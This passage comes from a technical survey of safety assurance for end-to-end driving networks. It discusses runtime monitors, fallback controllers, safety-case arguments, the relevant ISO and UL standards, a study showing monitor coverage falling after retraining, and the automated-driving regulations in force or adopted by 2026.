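Every checker is also limited to the rules its designers wrote. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated faulty high-level commands that made a car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of time or fuel. A Simplex monitor that checked only for unsafe driving detected none of these faults in 108 drives, and the success rate stayed at 44%. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its trip raised the rate to 73%.

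### Fallbacks that researchers have built

Zhang, Grieser and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of End-to-End Learning-Based Autonomous Driving through Runtime Monitoring*, put a rule monitor on a model car. The car's network, trained on recordings of a person driving by remote control, converts lidar measurements directly into steering angles and motor torque. If the monitor detects a violation of a predefined safety rule, it selects a strategy suited to that violation to bring the car into a safe state, instead of always stopping.

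A sudden switch between controllers can jerk the steering. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019), from the DeepNNCar project at Vanderbilt University, instead blends the commands of the two controllers and changes their weights while the car drives. If the network has weight k, the command is

k × network's command + (1 − k) × simple controller's command

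Blending works well when both commands are reasonable and close together. But if the two controllers choose opposite sides of an obstacle, the blend can steer straight at it, just as averaging did in training. Blending also weakens the Simplex argument, because the recovery region describes what the simple controller can do with full control. Engineers would have to show that the car can still recover while the network keeps part of the steering, or reduce the network's weight to zero at the region's boundary.

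Argus, which checks a planner's path three seconds ahead, is a more complete implementation. It looks for likely collisions, missed stop signals and a car that has stalled in a dangerous place. It enlarges the predicted outlines of the car and other road users to allow for errors. To avoid reacting to a single bad prediction, it takes over for a collision or a stop signal only after about four of the last five checks have found a hazard. It returns control after 20 checks without finding a hazard.

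In tests with UniAD on ten routes, Argus caught every violation when it took over after a single warning, but only 30% of the takeovers were necessary. When it waited for four warnings in five checks, it still caught every violation, and 67% of the takeovers were necessary. When it required eight warnings in ten checks, it caught only half of the violations.

In the main tests, Wang and colleagues ran Argus on 220 short CARLA routes full of hazards, both with positions estimated from camera images and with exact positions from the simulator. A route counts as a success if the car finishes in time without a violation.

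| Planner | Success alone | With Argus, cameras | With Argus, exact positions | Collisions per km alone | With Argus, cameras | With Argus, exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 15% | 33% | 39% | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | 14% | 40% | 52% | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 17% | 39% | 45% | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Argus roughly halved the collisions without changing the planner. But the cars still collided about four times per kilometre even with exact positions, so better perception alone would not have made them safe. Wang and colleagues prove that their fallback never runs into a road user ahead if perception and the model of motion are accurate. The remaining collisions must come from inaccurate predictions or from situations the proof does not cover, such as impacts from the side. No planner successfully completed any of 20 much longer routes, with or without Argus.

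Two things would have to change before Argus could run in a real car. With camera-based perception, each check took about 365 milliseconds. If each check had to finish before the next began, four would take about 1.5 seconds, half of the period that Argus predicts. The fallback's speed formula also assumes a braking rate of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what is possible with ordinary tyres on a dry road.

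### What NVIDIA and Waymo describe

NVIDIA, whose engineers built DAVE-2, no longer presents an end-to-end network as sufficient by itself. Its DRIVE AV driving software has two stacks, each a complete chain from sensors to a driving decision. According to NVIDIA's product page, one is a safety-certified perception and planning stack, and the other is an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the end-to-end stack does the core driving while the other runs in parallel as a guardrail, according to NVIDIA's announcement of the car. The CLA's system is Level 2, so the driver remains the final fallback.

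At a conference in September 2026, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described a system in which the classical stack and the reasoning stack each produce a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one (日経ビジネス, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026). The largest Alpamayo model has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA plans to compress it to about 2 billion for use in cars.

A guardrail, as in Simplex, lets the network drive until it breaks a rule, whereas an arbitrator continuously compares two paths and needs a way to choose between them when both look safe or both look dangerous. NVIDIA's descriptions do not explain how its arbitrator chooses, how often it rejects Alpamayo's path, or how many crashes it prevents. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* adds only that the company pairs Alpamayo with independent safety checks. The Safety Force Field is much better documented,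 with published principles and developer software, but NVIDIA's descriptions do not identify it as the arbitrator.

The certificates listed in NVIDIA's safety report cover development processes, the operating system and computer hardware. They are evidence that the platform runs software reliably, but not that the arbitrator picks the safer path. According to the same report, NVIDIA is still exploring how to judge which anomalies require a fail-safe response.

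Waymo has a separate onboard layer that checks every path its driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls it a hard backstop against paths that break a limit or risk a collision, and considers it essential for driving without human supervision. The layer is also AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning, so it is not the small, provable component used in a Simplex design. Waymo does not say how often the layer intervenes or what the car does after it rejects a path. The layer's contribution to safety can't be determined from Waymo's safety record, which covers the whole system.

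### Why keep the network if the fallback is trustworthy?

In all these designs, the fallback can be good enough to trust without being able to replace the network, because it has an easier job. It may only need to hold the lane for ten seconds or stop on the hard shoulder, and it can do so slowly and uncomfortably. It does not have to merge, find an address or negotiate a crowded junction.

A rough calculation shows how good it has to be. Suppose the network fails once in five hours, and the monitor catches 56% of failures and raises 2.4 false alarms an hour, like SelfOracle at its stricter threshold. After each alarm, the fallback drives for ten seconds. If the fallback would fail about once an hour when driving by itself, it fails in about 0.3% of takeovers. Failures per hour then come from three places:

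| Source | Failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Failures the monitor misses | 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.088 |
| Correct alarms after which the fallback fails | 0.2 × 0.56 × 0.0028 ≈ 0.0003 |
| False alarms after which the fallback fails | 2.4 × 0.0028 ≈ 0.007 |

The total is about 0.095 failures per hour, or one every 10.5 hours. A controller that fails once an hour is too unreliable to drive alone, but using it as a fallback doubles the time between failures. A perfect fallback would extend this only to 11.4 hours, because the monitor misses 44% of the network's failures. With a fallback that fails every ten minutes, the system would fail about once every 7.7 hours, and nearly a third of those failures would follow false alarms.

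The calculation assumes that the fallback drives as well as usual when the network fails. That is optimistic if both rely on the same camera and snow covers its lens. The objection is also stronger when the car cannot safely stop, such as halfway through a left turn across traffic. The fallback then has to judge gaps, predict other drivers and finish the turn, which is much of the network's job.

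## Putting tests, proofs and monitors into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers start with a claim about the whole car, divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. An assessor must then check whether the evidence supports each smaller claim, and whether those claims together imply the claim about the whole car. A case can fail the second check even when all its test results are sound.

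### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily a person could still control the car. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers would normally assign level D to steering out of a highway lane with no driver supervising. The standard applies if a failed memory chip corrupts the network's weights, but not if the network works exactly as trained and follows a shadow off the road.

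Under ISO 26262, a runtime monitor can count as a safety mechanism if it detects a fault and brings the car to a safe state in time. The standard also lets engineers divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. In the most extreme division, the network has no integrity level, and the monitor and its fallback must meet level D by themselves. The short checking program in certified control is a plausible candidate for this kind of monitor. SelfOracle is a poor candidate because it is also a learned network and has no written specification to verify it against.

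ISO 21448 covers harm that can occur without a fault, for example when the network follows a shadow. Engineers look for weaknesses in the design and for the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun on a wet road. They then test and improve the system until the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from conditions nobody has thought of. They can credit a monitor for the triggering conditions in which tests show that it prevents harm, but they also count its false alarms against it.

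ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It takes the safety requirements for the whole car as given and sets out what follows from them for the training data, the model's performance and monitoring after release. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard requires a traceable link between the car's requirements and the model's but gives no specific method for making one. A monitor can count as a protective measure around the model. If the monitor is an autoencoder, it would also need its own evidence about data and performance, because the standard defines an AI model as one that draws inferences without being completely defined by human knowledge. A fixed rule for following distance falls outside that definition.

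UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself. It lists topics that the safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no required mileage or failure rate. Developers can claim as much safety benefit from a monitor as they can justify, and they must consider what could make the network and the monitor fail together.

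### A case for a highway lane keeper

Suppose a company wants to sell a DAVE-2-type lane keeper for dry, divided highways in daylight, at up to 108 km/h. The network steers, adaptive cruise control sets the speed, and nobody has to watch the road. A monitor checks the camera images. If it raises an alarm, a simpler controller with its own lane detector stops the car on the hard shoulder.

The top claim is that the car unintentionally leaves its lane at most once in 100,000 hours. The figures are invented, but researchers have produced these kinds of evidence for such networks.

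| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The engineers know the conditions in which the car will drive | Hazard analysis, recorded drives | Conditions that nobody has recorded or imagined |
| 2. The network alone leaves the lane at most once in 10,000 hours | Closed-loop simulation, road tests | Needs about 30,000 hours without a failure |
| 3. Changes in exposure and small camera misalignments cannot push the steering past a safe limit | Formal proof | Covers only variations of the chosen images |
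| 4. The monitor and fallback prevent 90% of the network's failures | Closed-loop tests in which alarms control the car | The tested failures may be easier than the real ones |
| 5. The fallback can hold the lane and stop | Physical tests, calculated recovery region | Glare may blind both lane detector and network |
| 6. The computer runs all the software correctly | ISO 26262 development, deliberately introduced faults | Shared power supply or camera |
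| 7. The other claims stay true after release | In-service monitoring, new tests for each update | Rare failures take a long time to show up |

Sub-claims 3 and 5 support sub-claims 2 and 4. The proof in sub-claim 3 rules out one cause of failure but gives no failure rate, so it cannot replace road tests.

An assessor would reject this case for any version of PilotNet with published results. NVIDIA's best highway network of 2020 failed about once every five hours, which falls short of sub-claim 2 by a factor of 2,000. Even with a monitor and fallback that prevented 90% of failures, the car would still fail about once every 50 hours.

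A much better network could meet sub-claim 2. A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would cover 30,000 hours in a month. Sub-claim 4 would then be the least well supported, because its evidence has to come from failures, and a good network rarely fails.

### Why the two failure rates may not multiply

If the network fails once in 10,000 hours and the second layer misses 10% of the failures, the pair fails once in

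10,000 / 0.10 = 100,000 hours

Here a miss includes an alarm that comes too late and a takeover that fails. The calculation leaves out accidents caused by false alarms. It also assumes that the 10% miss rate holds for failures on the road, although engineers usually measure it on failures they provoke with simulated fog, corrupted images or badly trained networks. If real failures are harder to detect and the monitor misses 60% of them, the network and monitor together fail once every 10,000 / 0.60, or about 16,700, hours, so adding the monitor makes the car about 1.7 times as safe instead of ten times.

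Measuring the monitor's 10% miss rate on real failures removes most of the saving in test driving. To support a recall of at least 90% at 95% confidence, the monitor has to catch all of 29 failures. If the network fails once in 10,000 hours, collecting that many failures takes about 290,000 hours. Testing the network and monitor together would take only slightly longer, about 300,000 hours without a failure.

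In practice, some failures are easy for the monitor to detect and others are hard, and retraining the network changes the mix. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of easy failures and 60% of hard ones. The table shows the number of network failures in 110,000 hours of driving.

| Network | Easy failures | Hard failures | Network alone fails once in | Monitor misses | Pair fails once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
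| Before retraining | 10 | 1 | 10,000 hours | 10% | 100,000 hours |
| Retraining removes 8 easy failures | 2 | 1 | 36,700 hours | 23% | 157,000 hours |
| Retraining also adds 1 hard failure | 2 | 2 | 27,500 hours | 33% | 84,600 hours |

In the second row, the car becomes safer, but an engineer who still assumed a 10% miss rate would expect one failure in 367,000 hours. In the third row, the network fails much less often than before, but the car as a whole fails more often, even though the network's own test results and the monitor's old ones would both look good.

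### The City, University of London study

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) looked for this effect using an end-to-end network that drove through a simulated town in CARLA. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving, whereas DAVE-2 learned by imitating people. The monitor had no learned parts. It tracked obstacles with lidar and applied the emergency brakes when the car was going too fast for its distance from one.

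The researchers saved the network at five stages in training and left the monitor unchanged. They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random variations. First the network drove alone until it crashed or arrived. Then they replayed each recorded drive with the monitor, letting the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. If it had been free to brake throughout, a false alarm early in the trip could have slowed the car and kept it from reaching the hazard, so the two runs would not have been comparable.

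The monitor's coverage here means the share of crashes it prevented. The table compares the network's second version with its fifth and final version.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
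| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every traffic level, further training made the network safer on its own but made the monitored car slightly more dangerous. At the level with twice as many vehicles, training cut the network's own crash rate by 26% but raised the rate with the monitor by 18%. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned to handle many situations where braking used to help, so braking could not prevent a larger share of its remaining crashes. An assessor who reused the coverage measured for the second version would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km for the last version across the four traffic levels, but the observed average was 0.174.

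Training was not harmful overall, since with the monitor the last version still crashed much less than the first, which had 0.228 crashes per km in default traffic. The increase from 0.120 to 0.125 in default traffic is also small enough to be due to chance. The study covers a single training run of an immature network that crashed every few kilometres, and its design did not allow the monitor to cause accidents. Terrosi and colleagues present it as proof that the effect can happen and make no claim about how common it is. That possibility is enough that a safety case cannot simply assume coverage stays the same.

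The same effect is plausible for DAVE-2 with a camera monitor, though nobody has run the experiment. If engineers retrain the network on foggy images, it may stop failing in fog, where the monitor works well. Its remaining failures would then happen mostly on familiar-looking roads, where the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor would also keep raising alarms in fog that the network can now handle, unless the engineers retrain it too.

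### What this means for software updates

Terrosi and colleagues accept that testing the network and monitor together after every update is much more work than testing each separately. Engineers can run the old and new networks on the same simulated routes with the monitor connected, then compare the failures that remain. They should sort these failures by cause, since a new kind of failure that the monitor misses matters more than a small change in the total.

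Road evidence accumulates too slowly for frequent updates. The hundred test cars would need about 300 days to support the lane keeper's top claim, and monthly updates would replace the network long before then. The City study also gives reason to doubt that successive versions are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to the next.

A working paper on AI in vehicles similarly explains that regulated safety systems do not keep learning while customers drive the vehicles, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Retraining creates a new version, which must be verified, validated and assessed again before the manufacturer releases it under the UN's rules for software updates.

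Near misses can reveal a bad update sooner than crashes can. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on near-miss indicators to a UN working group, based on recordings that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, while time to collision had an AUROC of 0.832. A lane keeper would need a different measure, such as how close the wheels come to the line. Engineers would also have to show that the measure predicts actual lane departures, because a change in driving style could alter it without changing the danger.

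### The rules at the end of 2026

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, in two versions with largely the same technical content. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, and each country decides how to put it into national law.

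Regulation 185 is not yet in force and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Under the official notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect sooner, within about a month.

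Both versions require a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and an audited safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's procedures for managing risk throughout the driving system's life. The manufacturer must show that the driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and that its simulators and other test methods are credible. After release, it must monitor the driving system and report serious events, and the car must record safety-relevant data. At a meeting in March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The quality of the assessor's judgement therefore matters greatly.

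The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task, at Level 3 and above. A steering network alone does not qualify, but the example car might, because its other parts control speed and handle failures. If a human had to supervise the car, UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance would apply instead, and the driver would remain responsible.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU rules for driverless vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and for automated valet parking. It leaves automated lane keeping in ordinary cars to UN Regulation No. 157. The manufacturer must document a "safety concept", in effect a safety case, and the approval authority checks by inspection and testing that the argument holds and that the vehicle matches it. The manufacturer must also report on the system's safety in service. A 2026 amendment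 removed the limit on vehicle numbers for valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

The EU rules also contain concrete tests. For example, when a car travelling 60 km/h slower cuts in, an ordinary automated car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision at that moment is more than 1.64 seconds and the slower car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The rules also suggest a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. The example lane keeper, which leaves its lane once in 100,000 hours, would meet this target only if no more than one departure in 100 killed someone. At that limit, any deaths from other hazards would push the total above the target. If the monitor missed 60% of the failures, the limit would fall to one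 fatal departure in 600.

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, if the person in a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside, or stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. In Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China's industry ministry described the national standards as building on the global regulation, with more detailed requirements. They therefore probably include a safety case and in-service monitoring, which are both central to the global text.

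The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems, so manufacturers have no federal obligation to submit a safety case. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member country is expected to begin incorporating the global regulation, in whole or in part, and to notify the UN forum if it cannot. In July 2026 the agency instead began a consultation, open until July 2027, on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and monitoring after release. Federal monitoring of cars in service relies mainly on crash reports, which NHTSA collects for both automated and Level 2 systems. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew this reporting for three years in a reduced form. Without a safety case, the regulator cannot compare crash reports with what the manufacturer had promised.

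### Do learned systems need special assurance?

None of these rules yet has requirements specific to end-to-end networks. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group consider them. Its paper raises three concerns: nobody can see how such a network reaches a decision, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Japan suggests first identifying the problems, then discussing whether they call for special requirements, and only then changing the text.

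Terrosi and colleagues give a more basic reason for special treatment, which is that learned networks lack an explicit design derived from a specification. Developers also retrain these networks often, and an assessor has no useful record of what changed inside them. Philip Koopman, an American specialist in automated vehicle safety, says that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", the usual development process in which engineers break requirements down into parts and then test each part against them.

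Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz, the truck maker MAN and the chipmaker Infineon, think this overstates the difference. They attribute much of the difficulty to driving in an open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation, whatever kind of software they use. In their example, a pedestrian is about to step out between parked cars, and an ordinary hazard analysis shows that the specification omits hidden areas where a pedestrian might be. Hand-written and learned planners would both need this correction. For the learned system, it means requiring the training data to include hidden areas, labelled as such.

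They accept that some problems are specific to AI, including gaps in the training data, large changes in output after small changes in input, and decisions that are hard to explain. They propose analysing the car's behaviour first, with methods that suit any technology, and then adding AI-specific evidence where the analysis shows it is needed.

The worked case supports much of this view. Sub-claims 1, 5 and 6 would be much the same for a hand-written lane keeper. Even the City result applies to hand-written controllers, because a monitor's coverage depends on which errors the main controller makes, and updating hand-written code can change those errors too. Learning makes the problem worse because retraining can change the network's response to every image at once, whereas a programmer can usually list the functions that an update affects.

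The ordinary approach is harder to apply to DAVE-2. Suppose a hazard analysis shows that the lane keeper must cope with roadworks where old lane markings cross the new ones. Engineers can add recordings of roadworks and test whether the car gets through them, but DAVE-2 has no separate lane detector whose choice of line they could check. The network might have passed the test by following the car ahead, in which case it could fail on the same stretch when the road is empty.
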